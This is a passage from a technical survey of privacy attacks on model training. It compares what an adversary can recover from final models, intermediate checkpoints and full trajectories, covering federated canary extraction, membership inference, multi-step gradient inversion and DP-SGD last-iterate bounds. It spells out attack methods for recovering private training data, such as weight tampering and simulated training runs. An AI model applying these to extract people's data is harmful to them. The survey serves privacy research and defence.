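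Two of the attackers only prompted models. One had just the final model, and the other had the models from the victims' rounds. The second recovered more canaries, but Rashid and colleagues show both counts only as unlabelled bars. They write that a stronger attack, which also altered weights, beat the second attacker by 15–18%. If that figure is a share of all 200 canaries, as their other percentages are, the second attacker recovered roughly 75 to 81 canaries from GPT-2 and 89 to 95 from Gemma-2b, a larger model. The text has no similar figure for estimating the first attacker's count.

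Exact counts are available for a membership test on a third model, BERT. The test had to tell the 200 canaries from 200 similar sentences that were not in the training data:

| | Final model | Models from victims' rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries correctly flagged | 49 of 200 | 69 of 200 |
| Other sentences wrongly flagged | 67 of 200 | 62 of 200 |

For the canaries alone, using the earlier models raised the success rate from about 25% to 35%. But the test did worse than guessing with the final model, flagging more non-members than members, and was not clearly better than guessing with the earlier models. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the earlier models make membership easier to infer.

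The server told the second attacker which rounds included a victim, but a client can often work this out alone. The client fine-tunes the public starting model twice, once on ordinary sentences and once with invented secrets added. Unusual text such as card numbers mostly changes a few layers near the end of the network, so the client checks which fine-tuned model's changes each global model's changes resemble more. With one victim, this method found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it picked were correct. With ten victims, 79% of the picked rounds were correct, but this is less impressive than it looks because random client selection would put at least one victim in about 90% of all rounds.

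### Attacks that also alter the weights

Rashid and colleagues report higher counts for attackers who altered weights as well as observing them. For Gemma-2b, these were:

- 125 of 200 canaries when the attacker waited until training had ended, then exaggerated the weight changes associated with unusual text in the saved models before prompting them.
- 137 when the attacker also sent altered models to the server during training, which made the global model memorise more.
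- 142 when the server also gave the attacker the victims' own models from before averaging.

The attacker who recovered 125 canaries changed only their own copies of the weights, which a passive observer could do without interfering with training. The final-model attacker in this comparison could have altered the finished model in the same way but did not. Doing so would probably have helped. When Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 without any clients, tampering with the finished model raised the number of canaries recovered from 11 to as many as 32 of 200. The difference between 125 and the final-model count therefore reflects both access to earlier models and a better attack.

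Training doesn't always make a model forget the victims' data. In another test, the server made the victims take part in every round, and an attack using only the final GPT-2 model recovered 164 of the 200 canaries. Under random selection, even the strongest attack on GPT-2, with altered weights and the server's help, recovered only 139. Victims who took part in every round had done so both more recently and more often than those selected at random, so the test doesn't separate the effects of timing and repetition.

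### Training with added noise

Access to intermediate models added much less in the 2021 experiments by Nasr and colleagues. They attacked models trained with DP-SGD to measure how much of the leakage permitted by the proven $\varepsilon$ an adversary could actually achieve.

To measure this, they ran each attack about a thousand times, with and without the target example in the data, and counted its mistakes. If the attack has false-positive rate $FP$ and false-negative rate $FN$, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least

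$$\max\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-FP}{FN},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-FN}{FP}\right).$$

They then replaced both error rates with pessimistic values from a confidence interval. Their weakest adversary flagged 1.7% of the runs that included the target and 0.2% of the others, a ratio of 8.5, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 2.1$. After allowing for uncertainty about such rare events, they could claim only 0.31. With a thousand trials, even a perfect attack could not have scored above 5.60. A low measured $\varepsilon$ may therefore mean that little information leaked, that the attack was poor, or that there were too few trials.

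| What the adversary sees | What the adversary adds or changes | Proven $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the final model | Nothing malicious (one ordinary example) | 4 (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 |
| Final model | One malicious example | 2 (Purchase) | Slightly below 0.25 |
| Every intermediate model | The same malicious example | 2 (Purchase) | 0.25 |
| Every intermediate model | A new malicious example at each step | 2 (Purchase) | 0.37 |
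| Every intermediate model | A malicious gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Every intermediate model | A malicious gradient and the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

Only one comparison by Nasr and colleagues varies the adversary's access and nothing else. Two adversaries inserted the same malicious example, and the one who saw every intermediate model did only slightly better than the one who saw just the finished model.

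The adversaries who inserted gradients looked at changes in the weights instead of losses. They picked weights that barely changed during training and inserted a gradient of norm $C$, the maximum that clipping allows, which pushed half of those weights up and half down. The observer subtracted each iterate from the next and looked for that pattern. The noise along the pattern's direction has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so one step separates runs with and without the pattern by only $1/\sigma$ standard deviations. If the observer knows which $k$ steps included the pattern, adding up the changes from those steps increases the separation to $\sqrt{k}/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 4$ and 100 such steps, the separation is 2.5 standard deviations, enough to guess correctly in about nine runs out of ten.

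On ordinary data this attack reached only 0.3 against a proven bound of 1. Other examples' gradients also disturb the pattern, which in effect adds noise beyond what DP-SGD requires. To avoid this, the strongest adversary designed a dataset that the starting model already labelled perfectly, so its gradients were almost zero. It also set the learning rate to zero so that the added noise could not move the weights. The attack then reached 3.6 against a bound of 4. Because the weights never change in this setup, the observer would need to see the noisy updates themselves. The setup can't train a useful model, but the result leaves little room for a tighter privacy bound unless that bound assumes a weaker adversary or a different algorithm.

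### Using an early checkpoint for comparison

Rashid and colleagues' attacker looks for the point in training when the model has memorised an example most strongly. A checkpoint saved before the model memorised the example can also help someone test for membership.

A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some images are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. The strongest membership attacks allow for this by training many reference models without the target image and checking how those models score it. This is expensive. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replaced the reference models with neighbours, meaning similar images that the model had not trained on. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an image's label, its score is $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The attack compares the target's score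 with the neighbours' mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{target}} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A high $z$ suggests that the model trained on the target.

Neighbours must be similar enough to the target to show how a model would score it without training on it. But if they are too similar, a model that has memorised the target scores them highly too, which hides the difference. Rita and colleagues therefore scored the neighbours on an early checkpoint, which had learned general patterns but had not yet memorised particular images, and scored the target on the final model. Checkpoints from the first epochs worked best, and the attack weakened steadily with later ones.

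On CIFAR-100, with neighbours from the test set, the early checkpoint raised the share of training images identified from 74.9% to 99.0%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A simple attack based on the final model's loss identified 99.3% on the same dataset. The early checkpoint had therefore mostly fixed a weakness in the neighbour method, and the improvement doesn't show that it revealed something the finished model could not.

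On harder problems, the early checkpoint was more useful, but the finished model with reference models was still better. The middle column below uses neighbours from an image generator, which worked better than test images:

| Training images identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Loss on final model | Final model and early checkpoint | Final model and reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
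| CINIC-10, no defence | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.65% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DP-SGD | 2.2% | 4.4% | 13.9% |

In all nine settings Rita and colleagues tested, someone who could train reference models but lacked the early checkpoint did better than someone who had the checkpoint but no reference models. Computing power can therefore make up for some missing access, at least for membership inference on small image classifiers. An observer who also had the computing power could use both the checkpoint and reference models.

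These rates are higher than an outside attacker should expect, for two reasons. Rita and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the target images, which forces a model to memorise them, and they selected the early checkpoint with the highest leakage. A developer auditing its own model can select that checkpoint because it knows which images were in the training data, but an outsider would have to guess.

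### Why the results disagree

Forgetting probably explains much of the difference. A federated client's data can be absent for many rounds, so the final model may retain much less of it than an earlier one did. If a centralised run makes many passes over the same data and uses every example once per epoch, each example was last used less than one epoch before the final model, so earlier checkpoints have less to add. DP-SGD samples examples at random, but over many epochs it also returns to each one repeatedly. By this reasoning, earlier checkpoints should help most in language model pretraining, where the model may train on a document once, early on, and then on other text for hundreds of thousands of steps.

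Repetition has a similar effect. The 2023 version of *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* reports attacks on GPT-2 that recovered 117 of 200 canaries when the victims' data contained no extra copies, 155 with 50 repetitions and 168 with 200. It doesn't state which of its attackers produced these counts, so they measure the effect of repetition and not of access. Still, they suggest that the finished model would retain more of a frequently repeated secret, leaving an observer of training with a smaller advantage. Rashid and colleagues also used the Enron emails, where more than half of the 125 sensitive passages they identified occurred at least twice.

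The experiments also tested different attacks. An attacker with three guesses can generally recover a secret only if the model ranks it near the top of a very long list. If forgetting moves a phone number from 1st place to 64th, this attack fails, even though the model still assigns the number a far higher probability than nearly all the alternatives. A membership test could still succeed, because the adversary already has the number and only needs to check whether it was in the training data. A small amount of forgetting can therefore prevent reconstruction while barely affecting membership inference. Nasr and colleagues measured only membership inference. Unlike Rashid and colleagues in their main experiments, they also trained with noise that left less for any adversary to find.

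Finally, the attacks used different parts of the trajectory. A loss trace is the sequence of a model's losses on one example at successive iterates. Nasr and colleagues reduced each trace to its average or maximum, which discards the order. Suppose a model trains on one example between some checkpoints but not others, and its losses on that example are 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Its losses on an example outside the training data are 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8. Both traces average 2.4. The maximum test treats a low maximum as a sign of membership, so it would favor the wrong example. The training example's sudden drops and recoveries easily distinguish the two. An adversary with only the finished model can try to imitate such a trace, but an observer of training can calculate it exactly for any example they want to test.

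Neither Rashid and colleagues' prompting attacks nor Nasr and colleagues' loss tests recover an unknown example from changes in the weights. A loss trace can only test a candidate example. The prompting attacks treat each earlier model as if it were a finished one, so they benefit from attacking at a better point in training but don't use the difference between neighbouring iterates.

Rashid and colleagues also tried FILM, an older attack that finds a batch's words from its gradient and then uses a language model to put them in order. It produced sentences that closely resembled the training data, but none contained any of the 200 secrets, and some contained phone numbers that were not in the canaries. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the search favoured text to which the language model already assigned high probability. The gradients may still have contained the secrets, and a later method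 such as DAGER might recover them.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares the best available attack for each kind of access on the same training run. Rashid and colleagues come closest, but their final-model attacker didn't alter any weights and their observer didn't use gradient inversion. Better attacks on both sides could make the gap larger or smaller. The pipeline experiment by Dai, Lu and Zhou compared two kinds of access on the same records, but its attacker saw internal activations, which a sequence of weights doesn't contain.

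In a fair test, researchers would save every iterate of one ordinary training run, then give one team the final model's outputs, another its weights, a third a few checkpoints, and a fourth the full trajectory. The teams would need the same prior knowledge, computing budget and number of guesses. The team with the final weights should be allowed to train reference models and tamper with the weights, and the team with the trajectory should be allowed to do both and also invert gradients. To measure forgetting, the researchers could plant some canaries once near the beginning, some once near the end, and others throughout. They would also need to vary the batch size, because large batches make gradient inversion harder but don't prevent a team from prompting an earlier checkpoint.

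Such a test should include at least one run that starts from random weights rather than from a pretrained model, as fine-tuning does. The most successful single-step attacks on images work on untrained networks, and by the end of a long run the model may have forgotten the first batches.

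## Can an adversary fill in the steps it did not see?

Few observers see every iterate. A federated server gets a client's weights before and after local training but not in between, and someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may have only the base model to compare it with. To recover training data from such a partial record, an adversary must either roughly reconstruct the missing steps or use a property of the weights that holds regardless of what those steps were.

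### Gaps of up to 250 steps

If a federated client takes $T$ steps of plain gradient descent from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, the server can calculate the average of the hidden gradients:

$$\frac{\theta_0 - \theta_T}{\eta T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t.$$

Gradient matching also requires the weights at which the client computed each gradient, and the server knows only the first of those weights. In the one-weight example, the client with $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$ received $\theta = 1$ and returned 1.82 after two steps, so its average gradient was $-4.1$. The gradients of those two examples average $-4.5$ at $\theta = 1$, so a server that treated the update as a single step from 1 would find that the true data didn't match the update. The average is exactly $-4.1$ at $\theta = 1.16$.

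One way around this is for the server to simulate the client's training on candidate images, compare the result with $\theta_T$, and adjust the images to reduce the difference. The server has to guess the order of the batches, and it must replay all $T$ steps for each adjustment.

Surrogate methods avoid the replay by looking for weights, like the 1.16 above, at which the candidate data's gradient matches the average. SME, an earlier method, searches along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. With one weight and full-batch steps, a suitable point always exists. With more weights, there may be none on the path. If three steps had the gradients $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, their average would point equally along all three axes, while each gradient points along only one.

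Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, made two changes. Their search can leave the straight line, with a penalty that grows with the distance, and it averages the candidate images' gradient $g$ at two points on either side of a centre $\hat\theta$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(\hat\theta + h v) + g(\hat\theta - h v)\big], \qquad v = \theta_T - \theta_0.$$

The server adjusts the images, the centre and the spacing $h$ together until this average points in the same direction as the real update. On 50 CIFAR-100 images, searching along the line gave a PSNR of 21.5 dB. Letting the search leave the line raised the PSNR to 25.0 dB, and adding the second point raised it to 26.1 dB.

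In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) treat the update as an integral along a curve from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. Their method, PI-SME, estimates the integral from the gradients at seven points, which a standard rule places and weights, and adjusts the bend of the curve during the search. They tested the idea with a client's real images and all its hidden iterates. Over 250 steps, the gradient at the best single iterate had a cosine distance of 0.045 from the true average gradient, compared with 0.014 for the average of the gradients at two points on a curve. This comparison favours the curve, because they fitted its bend to the true average, while the single point had to be a real iterate.

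The table gives PSNR for clients with 50 images in batches of 10. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching at $\theta_0$ | 14.9 dB | 12.0 dB | 16.4 dB | 13.3 dB |
| SME | 21.5 dB | 18.2 dB | 21.4 dB | 20.4 dB |
| NL-SME | 26.1 dB | 23.9 dB | 24.2 dB | 22.7 dB |
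| PI-SME | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 24.4 dB |

The last row comes from separate experiments in which SME scored up to 1 dB higher than it does in this table, so neither of the two newer methods is clearly ahead on CIFAR-100. Ghosh and Bhattacharya report that PI-SME beats NL-SME by about 3 dB at 250 steps, but they used an earlier version of NL-SME with a single point.

Going from 100 to 250 hidden steps raised NL-SME's squared pixel error on CIFAR-100 by only about two thirds. The hidden steps protect the data so little partly because the client trained on the same 50 images 20 or 50 times. NL-SME's results improved as the number of steps rose from 5 to 25, then got worse. They also got worse as the client's dataset grew from 10 images to 200, although the number of steps grew too.

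It also helped the attacker that the networks were small and mostly untrained, and that Xia and colleagues assume the server knows the label of every image. In their one test on a network at several stages of federated training, an attack that simulates the local steps beat NL-SME on two of four measures of image quality after 20 rounds. The NL-SME surrogate takes less computation, but it may not always be the better choice.

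All three surrogate methods also got worse when Ghosh and Bhattacharya made the client's data less varied, reducing the number of image classes from 100 to 10. With fewer classes, the change in the last layer has fewer independent directions and so carries less information, but they don't think this fully explains the sharp drop in performance.

### A known start and a known end

Fine-tuning can leave a longer gap, with a public base model at one end and the released model at the other. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, extended simulation from one client's update to a whole training run. Their method, SimuDy, works as follows:

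1. Create a set of dummy images from random noise and give them labels, with the same number in each class.
2. Train the network on them from the real starting weights.
3. Compare the total change in the weights with the change in the real run, looking only at its direction. Add a penalty for rough, unnatural images.
4. Work backwards through the simulated run to find how each pixel affected the final weights, adjust the pixels, and return to step 2.

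Earlier methods avoided the simulation by assuming that an example's gradient keeps the same direction throughout training, so the whole run amounts to one large step. Tian and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the average cosine similarity between an example's gradients at different epochs. It was 0.93 for a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, where the assumption is reasonable, but only 0.60 for ResNet-18.

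They then fine-tuned ResNet-18 on small sets of CIFAR-10 images and scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and contrast and equals 1 for identical images:

| Training images | Average SSIM | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.314 | 1.1 hours |
| 50 | 0.198 | 6.1 hours |
| 80 | 0.217 | 12.8 hours |
| 100 | 0.095 | 13.7 hours |
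| 120 | 0.120 | 15.4 hours |

Reconstruction quality falls as the dataset grows, though not steadily. Tian and colleagues count about 80 of the 120 images in the largest test as reconstructed, but judging by the average of 0.12, many seem to be rough likenesses. The fourth step also requires storing the entire simulated run, which took 22 GB of memory for 120 images. An adversary with a few intermediate checkpoints could apply the same method separately to each stretch between them, which should reduce both memory use and the chance of error.

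SimuDy also recovered ten larger photographs from a vision transformer and short sentences from TinyBERT, a small language model. It recovered some sentences word for word and others with the right words in the wrong order, such as "goddess which helped us?" for "which goddess helped us?"

The attacker doesn't need exact settings. When the real run used batches of 20, an attacker who assumed batches of 12 or 32 did about as well after finding a suitable learning rate. The number of images matters more. When Tian and colleagues used 20 dummy images for a model trained on 40, the method blended several originals into one picture. With 60 dummy images, it recovered the 40 originals and left 20 spares. The spares had smaller total gradients over the simulated run (0.22 to 0.84) than the images that matched an original (1.12 to 1.95). An attacker could use this difference to discard the spares,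 although the evidence comes from a single experiment.

### When the two ends are provably enough

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proved that the first and last weights can be enough to recover a dataset approximately. Earlier guarantees applied only to infinitely wide networks. Theirs covers random-feature models, two-layer networks in which the first layer stays fixed at random values and only the second learns. If the second layer starts at zero and training converges, its final weights are

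$$\theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \varphi(x_i),$$

where $\varphi(x_i)$ is the first layer's output for example $i$ and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers. The attacker looks for $n$ inputs whose outputs combine to give $\theta^*$. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction closer to it than a chosen distance, which can be no larger than the smallest gap between two training examples.

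The theorem requires a width that grows with the input dimension $d$ and with $(S/c)^4$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the sizes of the $\alpha_i$ and $S$ is an upper bound on their total size. Since $S$ is at least $nc$, the width grows at least as fast as $d n^4$. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 300 billion neurons, ignoring constant factors. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* had suggested that reconstruction becomes possible when the number of weights is comparable to $nd$, which is about 300,000 here. The theorem also assumes that the attacker solves the search problem exactly, which no known method guarantees.

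Tansley and colleagues also show how to narrow the search. Without weight decay, the total change in an ordinary network's first layer still reveals a flat space containing the training inputs, as a single gradient does. On artificial data that filled 30 of 60 dimensions, searching only this space roughly halved the width needed for a good reconstruction.

### Estimating the mix of training data

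An attacker who can't recover individual records may still learn what kinds of data a developer used. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the proportions of different categories in a fine-tuning dataset. They create 15 pseudo-checkpoints by blending the base and fine-tuned weights:

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{final}}.$$

At each one, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly a training step on those texts would move the model towards its final weights. Texts from categories that were common in the fine-tuning data should move it more strongly. A small network, trained on other fine-tuned models whose category proportions are known, then estimates the proportions from these measurements.

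The categories were the classes in four text datasets, such as news topics. For BERT, the estimated share of each category was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for guessing that all categories had equal shares. For GPT-2, the error was 10.4 points. An attacker also needs samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

Surprisingly, real intermediate checkpoints gave worse estimates, with errors of 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2. The real path still contains at least as much information, because anyone who has it can also blend its first and last checkpoints. Huang and colleagues suggest that random batches make the real path noisier. Their small network also had only 32 fine-tuned models to learn from in each test.

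### Only the final weights

Without the starting weights, an attacker can't simulate the run or calculate the total change. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a way round this for some classifiers. When a two-class model already classifies every training example correctly, its loss can still fall if its weights grow, so training continues to enlarge them. For many ReLU networks, earlier theory shows that the direction of the weights settles at a $\tilde\theta$ that satisfies

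$$\tilde\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\tilde\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output and the label $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$. The final weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples, all taken at the final weights themselves. The starting weights drop out because the trained weights eventually dwarf them.

The attacker searches for images $x_i$ and numbers $\lambda_i$ that satisfy this equation. This method can recover only examples on the margin, which the model classifies with the least confidence, because $\lambda_i$ is zero for all others.

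Haim and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 500 images for a million epochs, using all the images at every step. One network classified CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, and Tian and colleagues estimate that the attack recovered about 50 of its training images. The examples it reconstructed well were on the margin, as the theory predicts. The results were much better when the first layer started with tiny weights, and worse after shorter training.

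According to Tian and colleagues, a 2023 extension by Buzaglo and colleagues handles more than two classes and networks that begin with a convolutional layer. It still needs either very small starting weights or weight decay. On a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 20 images, its reconstructions had an average SSIM of only 0.048.

### Many datasets fit the same weights

Even a perfect solution to these equations may be the wrong dataset. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* gives a simple example in which linear regression on the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ produces the same line, $y = x$, as regression on $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. More generally, it proves that attacks of this kind can match only the sum of the examples' loss gradients at the final weights, so they cannot distinguish two datasets with the same sum. A larger network has more gradient entries to match,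 so fewer datasets fit.

Seeing more weight vectors narrows the possibilities further. Some Bayesian methods release many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and an attacker can then require the sums to match at all of them. For linear regression, this reveals $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which an observer can also calculate from a full-batch trajectory.

In earlier experiments, Runkel and colleagues showed that noise and unseen photographs could reproduce a classifier's final weights. They also explain that such false solutions are easy to find because an image's loss gradient is close to zero when the classifier gives the desired output for it with near certainty. A dataset made of copies of that one image would therefore satisfy the equations almost perfectly.

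They found similar problems with Buzaglo and colleagues' method. When the search started from CIFAR-10 photographs that the model hadn't seen, most results resembled those photographs, and only one was a real training image. When it started from noise, some results looked like plausible photographs but didn't closely match anything in the training data. Haim and colleagues chose their best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker can't do.

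Runkel and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. That protection is fragile, though, because an attacker could run a membership test on each plausible result or check it against outside information. A legible name or number plate may be easy to verify even if most of the other results are false.

### Only queries

An adversary who can only query the finished model has no weights to work from. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, nevertheless imitate part of its history. Their attack, TrajectoryMIA, tests whether a given example was in the training data:

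1. Query the target model on images similar to its training data, and train a local copy to give the same outputs, a technique called distillation. Save the copy after each epoch.
2. Calculate the candidate example's loss on every saved copy, and add its loss on the target model itself.
3. Give this list of losses to a classifier that has learned to tell members from non-members.

To train that classifier, the adversary builds a second model with known training data and distils it in the same way. The adversary has this second model's real loss history but doesn't use it, because only a distilled history is comparable with the one distilled from the target.

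Easy and memorised examples can both have a low final loss, but the history helps to tell them apart. Among examples with similarly low final losses, Liu and colleagues found that the model's predictions settled after about 26 epochs for non-members and 35 for members. Late settling suggests that an example is hard, and a hard example with a low final loss was probably in the training data.

On the image dataset CINIC-10, the attack identified 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at least six times as many as any other attack tested. But the imitated trajectory omits much of what a real one contains. The local copy doesn't train on the candidate's true label, so its losses don't show when the target model trained on that example or how far the weights moved each time.

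### What the starting weights are worth

Tian and colleagues ran three methods on the same networks, which allows a rough comparison. Buzaglo and colleagues' method uses only the final weights. Loo and colleagues' method also uses the starting weights, but approximates the training run by combining gradients from its start and end. SimuDy uses both sets of weights and simulates the steps between them.

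| Average SSIM | Final weights only (Buzaglo) | Both ends, no simulation (Loo) | Both ends, simulated (SimuDy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 100 images | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-18, 50 images | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-18, 100 images | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| ResNet-18, 120 images | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.120 |

On the fully connected network, the starting weights made a difference only when the attacker used them to simulate the run. On ResNet-18 they helped both methods, but the comparison puts the final-weights attack at a disadvantage, because these networks started from pretrained weights and that attack works better with very small starting weights.

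Using the real starting weights may also reduce the number of false solutions. When Tian and colleagues started SimuDy from the wrong photographs, it still recovered the main object. For example, it turned a photograph of a white dog into the correct cat, though the background was too bright. Runkel and colleagues' attacks, which didn't use the real starting weights, mostly returned the photographs they started from. The two experiments used different networks and datasets, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference.

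In fine-tuning and federated learning, the attacker often already has the starting weights. A model trained from random weights is safer in this respect, unless the developer publishes its first checkpoint or enough information to regenerate it.

Missing steps protect the training data best when the gap covers many different examples. The largest tests here used 120 images for SimuDy and 200 for NL-SME, and both attacks benefited from repeated passes over the same data. None of these methods has come close to filling a gap as large as those between the later Pythia checkpoints. Saving checkpoints more often would weaken this protection, because each gap would contain fewer examples.

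## Does keeping the intermediate models secret protect the training data?

If a developer trains without adding noise, keeping the intermediate models secret clearly helps, because someone with only the final weights can't invert individual gradients. With DP-SGD the benefit is less clear, since the noise already limits what an observer of every step can learn. The usual guarantee has the same $\varepsilon$ whether the developer publishes every iterate or only the last. Theorists have proved a smaller $\varepsilon$ for the last iterate alone for some simple models, but there are counterexamples for neural networks.

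### Why the usual guarantee covers every iterate

The standard proof analyzes one training step at a time. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as a game in which one party runs a single step on one of two datasets that differ in one person's record, and an adversary who sees the update guesses which dataset was used. Removing the record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$.

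Many proofs measure how easy the guess is by the Rényi divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It has an order $\alpha > 1$, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to rare but revealing outputs. For two Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ and means $a$ apart, it equals $\alpha a^2 / 2s^2$. If the target is in every batch, each step therefore costs at most $\alpha/2\sigma^2$. The costs of successive steps add up, and a standard formula converts the total, $\rho$, into the usual $\varepsilon$:

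$$\rho = \frac{T\alpha}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

The bounds for each step can be added only if each one holds whatever the earlier steps produced, so the proof treats all earlier iterates as known to the adversary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a survey by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), points out that developers don't usually release those iterates. Theorists assume the iterates are released because there are few ways to analyse the final model on its own.

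Publishing the iterates of a correctly run DP-SGD therefore doesn't weaken the stated guarantee. The same is true of the optimiser's running averages, which the program computes from noisy gradients. The guarantee doesn't cover publishing batch lists or a log of the training loss, which is computed from the private examples without any noise. It also depends on the program running DP-SGD correctly, and Annamalai and colleagues report bugs in DP-SGD programs that weaken or break the guarantee.

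### An exact comparison for linear losses

A loss is linear if its gradient is the same at all weights. Such a loss has no minimum, so it isn't useful for training, but it allows an exact comparison. The final weights are the starting weights plus a sum of gradients and noise. Suppose the target contributes 1 to each step that uses it, and each step's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$.

If every step uses the target, its total contribution is $T$ and the total noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The final weights therefore separate runs with and without the target by $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ standard deviations. An observer of every step can do no better than add up the $T$ changes, which gives the same separation, so keeping the intermediate models secret adds no protection here. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, note that secrecy also doesn't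 improve the worst-case guarantee for full-batch training in general, because linear losses are the worst case.

Secrecy helps much more if only one of 1,000 steps uses the target. With $\sigma = 1$, an observer who sees the intermediate models and knows which step it was has a separation of 1 and guesses correctly 69% of the time. The final weights contain the noise of all 1,000 steps, so an observer who sees only those weights has a separation of about 0.03 and guesses correctly 50.6% of the time.

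### How later steps blur earlier ones

With most losses, the target also affects later gradients by moving the weights, which might preserve or amplify its influence. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can't happen if the loss is convex and smooth. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points, and smooth if its gradient changes at a rate of at most some number $\beta$. For such a loss, a gradient step with a learning rate of at most $2/\beta$ never moves two weight vectors further apart.

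In the one-weight model, for example, a step on the batch $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$ with a learning rate of 0.1 takes $\theta$ to $0.75\theta + 0.7$. If the target has pushed two runs 0.4 apart, the gap shrinks to 0.3 after one more step and 0.225 after two, while each step adds fresh noise to both runs.

Feldman and colleagues consider one pass over $n$ examples, one per step, with gradients no longer than $L$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each gradient. Replacing the $t$-th example moves the weights by at most $2\eta L$. The proof splits this distance equally among the $n - t + 1$ steps from that point on, and the noise in each step has to hide only its own share. The total cost is

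$$\rho = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{2\eta^2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{2\eta L}{n-t+1}\right)^2 = \frac{2\alpha L^2}{\sigma^2\,(n-t+1)}.$$

Only one step's noise protects the person whose record comes last, while the first person's Rényi privacy loss is $1/n$ as large. With $n = 1000$, $L = 1$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.5 for the last person and 0.08 for the first. If the developer published every iterate, $\varepsilon$ would be about 2.5 for everyone.

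Unlike keeping the batches secret, keeping the intermediate models secret can protect the data even when the order of the examples is fixed and known. That would suit training across many devices, where it is hard to hide who took part in each step. Feldman and colleagues also suggest finishing the run on public data, so that no private example comes near the end. But the protection holds only if nobody sees the model until enough steps have passed, which rules out ordinary federated learning, where the server sends out each new model.

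These results contradict a remark by Nasr and colleagues that, for convex models, releasing all the intermediate models is known to give an adversary no more power than releasing only the final one. In the example above, releasing them raises the first person's $\varepsilon$ from 0.08 to 2.5. The remark is right about the worst case of full-batch training, but not about convex models in general. Elsewhere in the paper, Nasr and colleagues correctly describe the guarantee for a final convex model as substantially stronger than the sum over steps. Convex theory therefore doesn't explain why their attack on neural networks gained so little from the intermediate models.

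### Training for many epochs

Most runs return to the same examples many times, so no example stays safely in the past. The usual bound then grows without limit as training continues. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the true privacy loss of the last iterate eventually stops growing if the loss is convex and smooth and training keeps the weights inside a region of diameter $D$:

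$$\rho \lesssim \frac{\alpha L^2}{n^2\sigma^2}\,\min\left\{T,\; \frac{nD}{L\eta}\right\}.$$

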